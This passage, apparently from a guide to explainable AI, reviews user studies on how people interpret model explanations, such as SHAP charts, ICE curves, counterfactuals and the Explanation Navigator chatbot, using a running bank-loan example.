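### Meeting the model's successes or its errors first

Users also bring expectations from their earlier experience of a model. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested how far the first few cases shape those expectations. The 110 students whose results they analysed used a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and ingredients. Their task was to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Half of the students saw the tool's strengths first, and the other half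 saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, including the video segments behind each answer and the tool's confidence in what it had detected.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on the tool too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Neither order led to both an accurate picture of the tool and good decisions. The order had a modest effect, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in mistakes.

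Explanations did not solve the problem. The students also had to predict whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search. Those who had seen explanations were right 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.1 per cent for those who had not, and guessing would give 50 per cent. But the students who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

Two larger experiments found much weaker effects. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, showed 713 people blurred photographs in which a simulated AI had drawn a box meant to mark a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the AI placed 60 per cent of its 40 boxes correctly, and the researchers varied whether its errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout.

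The three groups corrected the boxes about equally well and gave the AI similar ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness. They differed most clearly on the wrong boxes in the hardest photographs, where people's final boxes overlapped with the AI's by 19 per cent on average in the group that saw most of the AI's errors early, and by 24 per cent in the other two groups. In the second experiment, participants believed that developers had updated the AI between two sessions. The AI's performance in the first session did not measurably affect how much they agreed with it in the second.

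These experiments suggest that order matters less when people can judge each case by eye. They do not settle whether order affects a user's mental model, because participants never had to predict what the AI would do. A developer who decides that the bank's model is sound after seeing ten sensible charts is more like the cooking students. The bank could mix typical successes and errors in its training examples. It could also tell staff about each update, since Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear about one.

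### Clinicians who saw explanations from a biased model

In hospitals, the user is often an expert with a difficult task, and errors can cause serious harm. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help such users notice a faulty model. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

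Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Three of the descriptions came with predictions from a systematically biased model. The explanations were images based on the X-rays, and they showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant information.

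Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. The unbiased model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data*. The biased model made clinicians significantly less accurate, and Healthcare Dive reports that the explanations did not significantly help them.

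The evidence of bias was on the screen, but clinicians had to recognise it. Sarah Jabbour said in a University of Michigan statement that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". To recognise bias from a highlighted patch outside the lungs, a clinician must know that highlighting shows what influenced the model and that this patch should not have influenced it. The study also used only descriptions of patients, so it could not show whether clinicians look more carefully when a real person's health depends on it.

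More recent reviews disagree about whether explanations add much in medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions, and 88.5 per cent with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was small enough to be due to chance.

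By contrast, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. The cost-benefit account may explain the difference. When a heatmap marks a suspected lesion, a radiologist can check that spot, much as people could check a highlighted route through a maze. Highlighting part of a lung is less help in deciding which of three illnesses a patient has.

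Explanations can help even when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. When both the reader and the AI had started with a wrong answer, seeing the AI's explanation moved readers towards the right one. Perhaps a poor argument for a wrong answer made them think again, but they would have had to notice that the argument was poor, which many clinicians in the 2023 study apparently could not do.

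A simple warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that people took on less of an AI's bias when they were warned. It used an invented illness and invented tissue samples so that medical knowledge could not affect the results. Clinicians have that knowledge, along with habits and colleagues, so the warning still needs a trial in a hospital.

### The people around the user

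In most of these experiments, each person worked alone at a screen. At work, people discuss explanations, pass them on and use them to persuade each other. Hong and colleagues found that practitioners used interpretability tools as much to win the confidence of managers, auditors and clients as to understand their own models. Some said that merely providing an explanation reassured people because it showed that the team had done its checks, so an explanation can reassure someone who has not understood it.

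Trust can also spread without any explanation. One interviewee described colleagues rushing ahead and telling each other "we can all trust this AI thing", until nobody felt able to disagree. A new loan officer in such an office who finds a SHAP chart odd may assume they have misread it. Another interviewee thought doctors and nurses should challenge every result they receive, so the same chart might get a second look in a hospital.

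People who build models often struggle to explain them to others. Several interviewees could not tell what their colleagues did not know, and one described feedback meetings about models every three weeks, "over, and over, and over again". Such meetings can also improve how a model's predictions are displayed. One team learned from a doctor that a list of 200 ranked features was useless, and that the prediction should come with the five things doctors always look at. But a display that contains only what users expect could hide an unexpected feature that would reveal a fault in the model.

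Most of the interviewees were data scientists. They describe pressures that practitioners notice, not how often those pressures lead to misreadings.

*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) offers a theory of why the surroundings matter. The theory comes from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who used "sensemaking" to mean the way people fit surprising events into a story they can act on. The story has to be plausible and to suit the person's view of themselves and the people they answer to, but it does not have to be accurate.

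In the paper's example, a radiologist uses a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. A heatmap highlights the lungs, but also the edges of the image, where marks left by the imaging process happen to correlate with the diagnosis. The radiologist could conclude that the patient must have coughed and moved. This would explain the highlighted edges, so the radiologist has no reason to suspect the model.

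Kaur and colleagues turn Weick's theory into seven claims about interpretability tools. They present the claims as a research agenda and illustrate them with imagined cases. Other studies have tested parts of some of the claims.

| Claim | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| People take in the explanations that support a positive view of themselves | Indirect: experiments on confirmation bias, described below |
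| The social setting changes how well explanations work | Interviews by Hong and colleagues |
| Explanations do harm if people see them before thinking for themselves | Mixed: deciding first helped people catch an AI's errors about meals, but people judging loans still gave up correct first answers |
| The order of explanations affects understanding | Indirect: Nourani and colleagues and Pesenti and colleagues varied the order of a model's successes and errors instead |
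| Interruptions, and the emotions they cause, change what people understand | An imagined case about a police officer |
| Highlighting different parts of an explanation changes what people understand | Partial support: many of the 119 practitioners' wrong answers matched the most eye-catching part of a chart |
| People with a plausible explanation do not look for the accurate one | Partial support: data scientists rated a model about as ready for use when rearranged labels made its least important features look most important |

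Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) ran the experiments on confirmation bias. In one of them, property professionals estimated the asking prices of real German flats. Explanations of an AI's predictions changed how much weight people gave to different details and what they believed affects prices. But people adjusted their beliefs in a biased way, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. An agent who already overrates balconies might accept an explanation that attributes a large share of the price to them and dismiss one that doesn't. The finding supports the claim that prior beliefs shape what people learn, but it doesn't show that people are protecting their identity.

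Kaur and colleagues also suggest designs that would make people more sceptical. A tool could show a doctor patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses, list the features that mattered least, or have each member of a team review a case alone before they discuss it. The paper does not test these ideas, and the maze studies give a reason for caution, since every extra item takes effort to read. A similar patient with a different diagnosis may be worth that effort because the doctor can check the prediction against it, but a list of the least important features may only add more to read.

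### Questions to ask before choosing a display

A designer can find out much of this by watching people work for a few hours and asking:

- **What will the user do with the answer?** An officer who only has to state the reason for a refusal needs less than one who will advise the customer on how to get the loan.
- **How hard is the task without the tool?** If an officer can read the whole file in two minutes, an explanation has little effort to save. A business application with 200 pages of accounts is different.
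- **Could the user tell from the display that the model is wrong?** Showing the recorded debt of £20,000 beside its bar lets an officer compare it with the file. The bar alone does not.
- **What does the user gain by being right?** If the bank rewards officers for the number of loans they grant, they have a reason to check refusals and little reason to check approvals.
- **How much time does the user have, and how often does someone interrupt?** Anything essential should be visible in the time that officers spend on a normal file on a busy day.
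- **What has the user already seen the model do?** Someone who has met only its successes needs to see some typical errors, and someone who started with a bad week needs to see where it does well.
- **Who else will see the explanation, and what happens to a person who questions it?** If a junior officer would have to contradict a manager to report an odd chart, the bank needs another way for them to report it.

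## Choosing a form of explanation people can reason with

A designer who knows what users will do with an explanation, and how long they have, still has to decide what to put in it. The bank could show its officers the whole formula or none of it, list two features or eight, and use weights, rules or examples of changes. Showing more of the model can make people worse at noticing its mistakes.

### How many features, and whether to show the formula

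*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York flats with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. The weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight features of each flat, and the two models predicted the same price for almost every flat, so only the presentation differed.

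In the first experiment, participants practised on ten flats and then saw twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw two features with visible weights guessed the model's predictions best, while those who saw eight with visible weights did worse than even the people who saw no weights. The best and worst groups differed by $129,000 on flats that sold for $1.2 million on average.

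Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary flats, people who saw two visible weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw eight features and no weights. All four groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prediction every time.

The researchers invented the last flat, which had 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms, to test whether people would notice a mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted an absurd $1.5 million. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who could not. The table gives the size of this disadvantage in standard deviations, calculated from the published test results.

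| Experiment | People | What was different | Disadvantage of visible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 |
| 3 | 999 | People priced every flat themselves before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction first | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A red message said the mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual | No clear difference |

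Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information and drew their attention away from the flat. This would explain why the disadvantage disappeared when people had already studied the flat or been warned to look at it, but nobody recorded where participants were looking. The visible sum may also have made the price seem justified, since anyone could check that three bathrooms added $1,050,000, and a warning would help with that problem too.

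The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first and hiding the weights until users ask for them. The bank could try the warning on applications unlike any its model learned from. But it shouldn't hide the weights from everyone, because they can help an auditor find faults even if they distract someone pricing a flat. The researchers designed the three-bathroom flat after seeing in the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms.

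### Models that match an idea people already have

A model does not have to be simple for people to predict it. Most people could predict how a huge neural network would label photographs of cats and dogs, because they already know the difference. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, turn this observation into a theory. They propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if the idea behind it meets three criteria:

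- **Available:** the idea comes easily to mind in that setting. People looking at a social media feed readily think of likes, but not of commas.
- **Compact:** people can treat it as one idea. "Engagement" can be compact even though it covers likes, replies and views, but a mixture of likes, rudeness and punctuation is not.
- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the idea as the person would. A filter for rude posts is not aligned for someone who disagrees with it about what is rude.

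The criteria match three steps in using a mental model: recognising what the system responds to, combining this into one picture, and applying that picture to a new case. They also depend on the user, since a doctor may see a set of symptoms as one compact idea where a patient sees a long list.

The researchers tested the theory on 1,250 people and 25 ways of ranking political posts, with about 50 people for each. Participants spent at least a minute studying a ranked feed and trying to work out the rule. They then answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. Each question showed one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, and asked which ranked higher, so someone guessing would get about 50 per cent right.

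Participants averaged 85 per cent on the algorithms that met all three criteria and 54 per cent on the rest. They scored higher on the hardest algorithm that met all three (79.6 per cent) than on the easiest of the others (61.6 per cent). The next table breaks the results down by criterion. Its percentages are estimates for a typical participant from the paper's statistical model, so they differ slightly from the plain averages.

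| Criteria met | Example of a ranking rule | Algorithms | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Most likes | 5 | 89% |
| Available and compact | Most likes, with random errors added | 4 | 58% |
| Available and aligned | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | 4 | 53% |
| Compact and aligned | Largest share of commas in the punctuation | 4 | 58% |
| Available only | A mixture of four conservative values, rated inaccurately | 2 | 49% |
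| Compact only | Most first-person pronouns, with random errors | 2 | 53% |
| Aligned only | A formula for pronouns, word length and punctuation | 2 | 58% |
| None | The same formula, with random errors | 2 | 48% |

Meeting two criteria was hardly better than meeting one. Complexity mattered much less. People predicted a neural network's severe toxicity ratings well, but predicted poorly when the rule was a simple count of first-person pronouns.

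The researchers call the three criteria necessary and sufficient. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that people predict algorithms much better when all three hold. One problem is that the researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which criteria, and they acknowledge that each criterion is a matter of degree. Alignment also nearly guarantees the result, because someone who has found the right idea and applies it as the algorithm does will predict correctly by definition.

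People could also score well without understanding the algorithm. About 8 per cent of participants got at least 80 per cent of the answers right while describing a rule that had little or nothing to do with the real one. One woman put shorter posts first and scored 87 per cent, although the algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Her rule worked because length happened to correlate with the real ranking in those posts. People can therefore score well on an algorithm that does not meet the criteria, at least with a limited set of examples.

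An earlier version of the study partly contradicted the theory. People did better than chance at predicting an algorithm that ranked posts by likes divided by views, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. The researchers traced this to similar coincidences, and a follow-up showed that accuracy fell on posts without them. They then replaced that algorithm, and two others that were hard to classify, before running the larger study. Their explanation is plausible and they report all of this openly, but leaving out a troublesome case makes the larger study weaker evidence for "if and only if".

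The most important limit for designers is that participants saw rankings without an explanation, so the experiment shows which rules people can discover but not which they can use once told. If a label says that a feed ranks posts by commas, people don't have to work that out. People who described the rule completely correctly scored 97.5 per cent, so finding the rule was the hard part. An explanation might therefore help most with models whose idea is compact and aligned but not available.

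A label would help less with a rule that isn't compact. An officer who reads that age counts against low earners but in favour of high earners still has to remember both parts of the rule and apply the right one. The bank could use the three criteria to find rules that officers are likely to struggle with, then test officers on those rules.

### Rules or weights

Designers who want to explain a whole model compactly usually choose between weights and rules. For applicants of the same age as the refused one, the bank's weighted sum might start at −0.10, add 0.02 for every £1,000 of income, and subtract 0.01 for every £1,000 of debt. The refused applicant earns £40,000 and owes £20,000, which gives −0.10 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.50.

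A set of rules for the same people might refuse anyone who earns less than £40,000 and lend to the rest only if they owe £5,000 or less. Researchers often draw such rules as a decision tree, with one question at each fork. These rules are easy to apply and give the right answer for the refused applicant, but they also refuse someone who earns £60,000 and owes £20,000, whom the model would give 0.90. A short tree can't express a steady trade-off between income and debt. Weights can, but a single weight for debt can't express a rule such as "owing less helps, but owing nothing hurts".

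*Rules or Weights* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) describes earlier research in which rules helped people predict a model with less effort, and other research in which weights worked better. In the paper's own experiment, 340 people made 27,600 judgements about a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six features. Participants saw weights, a decision tree or a mixture of both. They predicted the network's answers and, in a separate task, changed one feature to get a different answer.

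Weights helped most with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear. This fits the bank example and suggests choosing the form that matches the model. It also means the experiment does not show which form people generally reason with better. Both explanations were simplified copies of the network, so part of the difference may come from how well each copy matched it.

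People also predicted the network's answers less accurately when they had to remember the tree than when they could read it. Their accuracy did not drop in this way with weights. Changing a feature to get a different answer was harder than predicting an answer, whichever explanation people saw.

An earlier study, in which the researchers asked 24 students to think aloud, helps explain these results. Students with weights either did rough sums or judged by eye which features were high and which way each one pushed the prediction. Students with a tree followed it from the top, and when working from memory they could get lost at any fork. One "remembered the wrong [threshold] number". When they had to change an answer, some repeated their previous change. The researchers' analysis of the main experiment found this strategy the least effective.

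### Simulating a user's mistakes

Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into CoXAM, a program that imitates a person using weights or rules, so that researchers can predict where people will go wrong before running a large study. In three stages, it simulates how a person tries to remember the explanation, weighs the evidence, and decides how much effort to spend.

CoXAM stores each piece of an explanation as a separate memory. A memory becomes easier to recall each time the simulated user reads or recalls it, and harder as time passes:

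A = ln(Σ tj^−0.5) − m + noise

A is the memory's activation, tj is the number of seconds since its j-th use, and m is the number of ways the memory fails to match what the simulated user is looking for. Recall succeeds only if A is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is −1.5, everything matches and there is no noise. A weight that the user read 100 seconds ago and again 10 seconds ago has an activation of about −0.9, so the user recalls it. A weight that the user read only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of about −2.3, so the user has forgotten it.

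A decision tree is hard to use from memory because a person has to recall every part of a path to follow it. A path through two questions has seven parts: two features, two thresholds, two branches and the final answer. If each one has a 90 per cent chance of being recalled, independently of the others, the chance of recalling all seven is only 48 per cent. A person who forgets one of several weights, however, can still make a rough judgement from the others.

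The next stage turns what the user remembers into an answer. With weights, the program divides the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of its parts. If income pushes towards a loan by 0.30 and debts push against it by 0.10, the strength of the evidence is 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 0.5. If debts push against it by 0.29, the strength is only about 0.02. The chance of choosing the answer that the evidence favours is:

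P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ae / s²))

Here e is the strength of the evidence, a is the effort and s is the amount of mental noise, which is set to 1 in both cases below. In the clear case, raising effort from 1 to 3 improves the user's chance from 73 to 95 per cent but takes almost six times as long, according to the paper's formula for time. In the close case, the same increase in effort improves the chance only from 51 to 53 per cent and takes nine times as long.

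In the last stage, the program picks the strategy and level of effort that best balance accuracy and speed, so a simulated user often answers close cases quickly and badly, as a busy officer might. The program also answers at random 5 per cent of the time, to allow for slips.

The same researchers built a second program for feature-attribution charts. In *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students thought aloud while predicting a model's answers from five features. Some charts showed only how important each feature was, and others also showed which way it pushed the answer. When the charts showed direction, every student added up the bars, or at least the largest ones, which is a sound method. When the charts didn't, students used three different methods. In one, which was badly flawed, a student decided that the answer was "type 1" whenever one feature was more important than another,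 and ignored the values of both.

Designers can conclude from this that a chart should show direction as well as size. The researchers also had students make predictions without the chart, because students who could see it could just add up the bars.

In CoAX, the simulated user compares a new case with remembered ones, weighting each by how similar it is and how long ago the user saw it. Suppose a simulated loan officer has seen two applications. The bank refused the first, a close match (similarity 0.9) seen 100 seconds ago, and approved the second, a poorer match (0.5) seen 10 seconds ago. If memory fades with the square root of time, the weights are 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 for refusal and 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 for approval. The officer therefore predicts a loan with a probability of 64 per cent, because the poorer match is more recent.

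Limited attention causes another kind of mistake. If the simulated officer compares only debts and age, applicants who match on both will look identical even if their incomes differ. The officer will then miss how the effect of age depends on income.

Both programs matched people's answers better than standard machine-learning methods did, and CoXAM reproduced most of the patterns in the experiment with wines and mushrooms. But the researchers tuned CoXAM's settings to people's answers, and matching those answers is easier than predicting how people will respond to an untested display.

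A simulated user also has only the strategies its programmers gave it. Neither program could reveal that the refused applicant expects to gain 0.10 by clearing the debts unless someone had already observed that mistake and added it. The researchers hid the real meaning of the answers behind neutral labels to keep prior knowledge from interfering, so the programs do not include the beliefs about borrowers that a loan officer brings to a chart. They also cannot react to a colour or a confusing label. The bank could use such a program to narrow ten designs to two, but it would still have to test those two on officers and applicants.

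### One change or a range

A counterfactual explanation can also take more than one form. The bank could tell the refused applicant that they would have been approved with a debt of £5,000, or that they would have been approved with any debt from £0 to £5,000. The range gives the applicant more information. At the other bank, whose model penalises people with no debts, the range might be £1,000 to £5,000, and the applicant would learn that paying off all their debt could lead to another refusal.

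*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms in a study of 236 online workers, who estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Each person saw no explanation, SHAP scores, single counterfactuals or ranges. They first estimated 20 prices with the AI's prediction and any explanation on the screen. For 20 more houses, they had to guess both the real price and the AI's prediction before seeing either. For the last 30, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it.

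In the first part, people who saw ranges made smaller errors than people with no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The improvement was 0.12 with single counterfactuals and 0.10 with SHAP scores, but only the improvement with ranges was statistically significant. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, and the gap between ranges and single counterfactuals was only 0.04. The researchers conclude that ranges are superior, but the study is better evidence that ranges beat no explanation than that they beat single counterfactuals.

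Ranges may not have improved understanding at all. In the second part, which tested whether people could predict the AI, no group did significantly better than another. In the third, people who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than people with no explanation, but only when they had all the facts about the house. They may have estimated prices better in the first part only because they stayed closer to the AI's figure. The bank would have reason to try ranges because they contain something applicants need to know, but this experiment does not show that people will understand them better.

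### Names and units

Even a simple model in a sensible form can confuse people if its features are badly named. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Colorado who screen reports of possible child abuse. The screeners decide as a team whether to investigate, usually within ten minutes. A model gave each child a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

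The model was a LASSO regression, a weighted sum that gives many features a weight of zero. Such models count as glass boxes, but this one had 461 features, and the team struggled to present them clearly. After using the model's score on real past cases, one group of screeners said they did not know "enough of what the score means" to use it accurately.

The researchers built a tool that explained each score with SHAP bars, then tested it on 12 people from outside the field and 13 screeners. They changed the wording and layout to deal with several sources of confusion:

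| Source of confusion | Change |
|---|---|
| The display listed more than 400 features | It shows ten at first and the rest on request |
| A child's age appeared as a number and again as several age bands, so one could have a long bar and another none | It shows age once, with the contributions added together |
| "Child has siblings: False" | "Child does not have siblings" |
| A "positive" contribution means a higher score to a data scientist, but a higher score is bad news to a screener | It calls features "risk factors" and "protective factors" |

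None of these changes altered the model. The researchers did not measure whether the changes improved understanding or decisions, and the tests used artificial data about children. Screeners said the page of SHAP bars helped them in 92 per cent of the cases they reviewed, but their comments are more useful than this figure because they can serve as a list of mistakes to look for.

The bank can check its own labels in the same way. An officer who reads "debt_total: 20, −0.10" has to guess both units and the comparison. "Debts of £20,000 (average £10,000) lowered the score by 0.10" states all three. If the model also has a feature for whether the applicant left the debt question blank, the tool could combine that feature's bar with the one for total debt, although a developer looking for faults would need to see them separately.

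Some features won't make sense to people even with better wording. One participant saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a child's risk score, and wrote "I can't imagine" that this was protective. The explanation may have described the model accurately. Perhaps records were incomplete for families with little previous contact with the authorities, and the model had learned to associate missing dates with lower risk. A clearer label would only make the odd result easier to notice. The developers would then have to find out why the model used the missing dates and decide whether it should.

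## Showing what an explanation cannot tell

Clear labels help people read a chart, but someone who reads every label correctly can still draw a conclusion the chart does not support. The refused applicant does this when they expect to gain 0.10 by paying off their debts. To prevent such mistakes, a designer has to make clear what the chart leaves out.

### Easy to read, easy to misuse

In their 2024 experiment, Xuan and colleagues tested 200 mostly non-technical people on what explanations contained and left out. Participants read about models that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). The models were simple enough for the researchers to explain exactly, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused participants' mistakes.

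Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- **Decision surface:** a map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay the same.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse one person's prediction.
- **Model architecture:** the model's whole formula or decision tree.

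For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false, and the correct answer for the other was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | In-scope statement correct | Out-of-scope statement correct |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
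| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | About 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression results.

People read decision surfaces and feature importance best and rated them easiest to understand, but rarely noticed what these explanations left out. Xuan and colleagues conclude that clearer explanations are more likely to mislead, but the evidence comes mainly from counterfactuals, the only type that differed significantly from the others on out-of-scope statements. Model architecture was just as hard to read as counterfactuals, yet people recognised its limits barely more often than they recognised those of a decision surface. The results show that people overread even clear displays, but not that clarity causes the overreading.

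One out-of-scope statement about the decision surface was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven measurements. The researchers had picked the two measurements for each map at random from those the model used, so people who agreed with the statement were reading meaning into a random choice.

Xuan and colleagues found statistically significant overconfidence on out-of-scope statements only for feature importance and model architecture, so it may not occur with every kind of display.

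### Leaky explanations

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that an explanation's success depends partly on what its reader takes from it, and that missing pieces make misunderstanding more likely. The interviews in *Explanation Navigator* show how people fill in those pieces. Xuan and colleagues call explanations with missing pieces leaky, adapting the software term "leaky abstraction" for something that hides complicated details from its users, who then run into trouble when they need to know them.

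All nine interviewees could use an ICE curve to see how changing a feature would change the score, but they all also used the curves to rank the features by importance. One thought the record of on-time payments had mattered most because it had "the steepest curve".

The bank's model shows why this does not work. Suppose a second applicant has the same income and age as the refused one but owes £10,000, the average. Both have the same ICE curve for debt, because they differ only in debt and the curve covers every debt figure. Compared with the average application, debts took 0.10 off the first applicant's score and nothing off the second's. Nobody could work out these different contributions from the slope, which is the same for both applicants. Slopes for different features are also hard to compare, since one might be per £1,000 and another per year of age.

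The second applicant could make the opposite mistake. Clearing their debts would add 0.10, but they might conclude that the model ignores debts because their SHAP chart has no bar for them. Bilodeau and colleagues warn against this inference too. They cite a medical study whose authors took near-zero Shapley values, which are what SHAP calculates, to mean that certain entry rules for a clinical trial had no effect on its survival results. In general, a Shapley value of zero does not establish that a feature has no effect.

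The interviewees made other unsupported inferences as well. The last column below suggests what a designer could show instead.

| Display | Unsupported conclusion | Interviewees (of 9) | What could answer the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | A feature's bar shows what would happen if the feature changed | 4 | ICE curve |
| Counterfactual | The features in the smallest change mattered most to the decision | 7 | SHAP chart |
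| Counterfactual | If a feature has to rise, its current value must have lowered the score | 4 | SHAP chart |
| ICE curve | The steepest curve belongs to the most important feature | 9 | SHAP chart |
| ICE curve | The curve's height at the current value shows that feature's contribution | 6 | SHAP chart |
| ICE curve | Other applicants have the same curve | 9 | Other applicants' curves |

Whether each of these displays is leaky depends on the question. The ICE curve for debt is the right display for the refused applicant who wants to know what clearing the debts would do, and it becomes leaky only when someone uses it to rank features.

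### Why more explanations did not correct the mistakes

Providing missing information does not always prevent misunderstanding. Xuan and colleagues showed the interviewees all three displays on one dashboard. Together, these contained the answers to all of the interviewer's questions, but people often chose the display they found most intuitive and used it for everything. One ranked the features by their ICE curves, found that the SHAP chart seemed to give the same ranking, and took this as proof that the curves were a valid way to rank features. Another did not understand the purpose of the increases and decreases on the SHAP chart, and relied on the ICE curves alone.

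Next, the interviewees used a chatbot. Like the simple one He and colleagues tested, it matched each question to an explanation that could answer it. For example, it answered a question about the most important features with a SHAP chart. But it didn't tell people why the chart they were using was the wrong one. After reading about SHAP, one interviewee still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones.

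The interviews included nine people and no comparison group, so they cannot show how often extra explanations fail. They do show that a person can look at the right chart and still keep a mistaken idea.

### How the Explanation Navigator works

Research on teaching suggests a better approach, which is to state the wrong idea, explain why it is wrong and offer a better one. Students often keep a misconception after reading only the correct account, but are more likely to give it up if the text does all three. Xuan and colleagues designed the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot, to do something similar. For each kind of explanation, the chatbot stores a description of the explanation's purpose, how the software produces it and what people cannot conclude from it. A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the user's questions and writes the replies, while ordinary code calculates the charts.

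At the bank, the four steps might go like this:

1. **Identify what the user wants to know.** The applicant is looking at the SHAP chart and asks what would happen if they cleared their debts. The software classifies this as a question about changing a feature.
2. **Check whether the current display can answer it.** The software compares the question with its description of SHAP charts and finds a mismatch.
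3. **Explain the mismatch.** The applicant reads that the bar compares their debts with the average, so it does not give the effect of clearing them.
4. **Show an explanation that can answer the question.** The ICE curve for debt appears while the SHAP chart stays on the screen, and the applicant can read off a score of 0.70 at zero debt.

The software skips the last two steps if the current display can already answer the question. The researchers checked 100 of the questions people had asked and found that the software had picked a suitable tool for 83 of them.

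### The trial with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues then tested the Navigator online. Participants saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves for people applying for a higher credit limit. About a third had only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed. Another third also used a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, which the researchers call scope disclosure. The rest used the full Navigator. Both chatbot groups had to ask several questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered, without the chatbot, ten questions about two new applicants.

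| Correct answers | Explanation only | Scope disclosure | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, in-scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, out-of-scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, out-of-scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These sub-scores are a better guide than the paper's overall scores, because two of the overall scores for the SHAP groups are four to five points higher than the sub-scores imply.

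People became better at distinguishing questions the explanation could answer from those it could not. With the full Navigator, in-scope scores rose by about 13 points for both SHAP and ICE. If the chatbot's constant mentions of limits had only taught people to answer "cannot tell" to everything, those scores would have fallen.

It is less clear why they did better. The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, against 10 for the group with only the explanation, so they had more time to learn. They also had instructions to find out what they could and could not learn from the explanation. Some of the suggested questions were close to those in the test, such as whether a better on-time payment rate would raise the applicant's score. The group without a chatbot got none of this practice, although its instructions did mention that the test was about whether the chart gave enough information.

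The comparison between the two chatbot groups is fairer because they had the same instructions and spent a similar amount of time. The full Navigator raised out-of-scope scores by a further 16 points for SHAP and 26 for ICE. Seeing a suitable explanation therefore seems to help people understand the limits of the first one, perhaps because they can compare the two. But no group received extra explanations without scope disclosure, so the trial can't show whether the extra explanations would have worked alone. The only evidence that they would not comes from the nine interviews.

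The out-of-scope questions are also strict, because the test counts an answer as a mistake if the SHAP chart does not establish it, even if the answer is true. For example, someone may be right to say, from common sense, that paying more bills on time would make the model give a higher score, but the test still marks this wrong. A low test score on these questions therefore means that people read too much into the chart, but their beliefs about the model may still be true.

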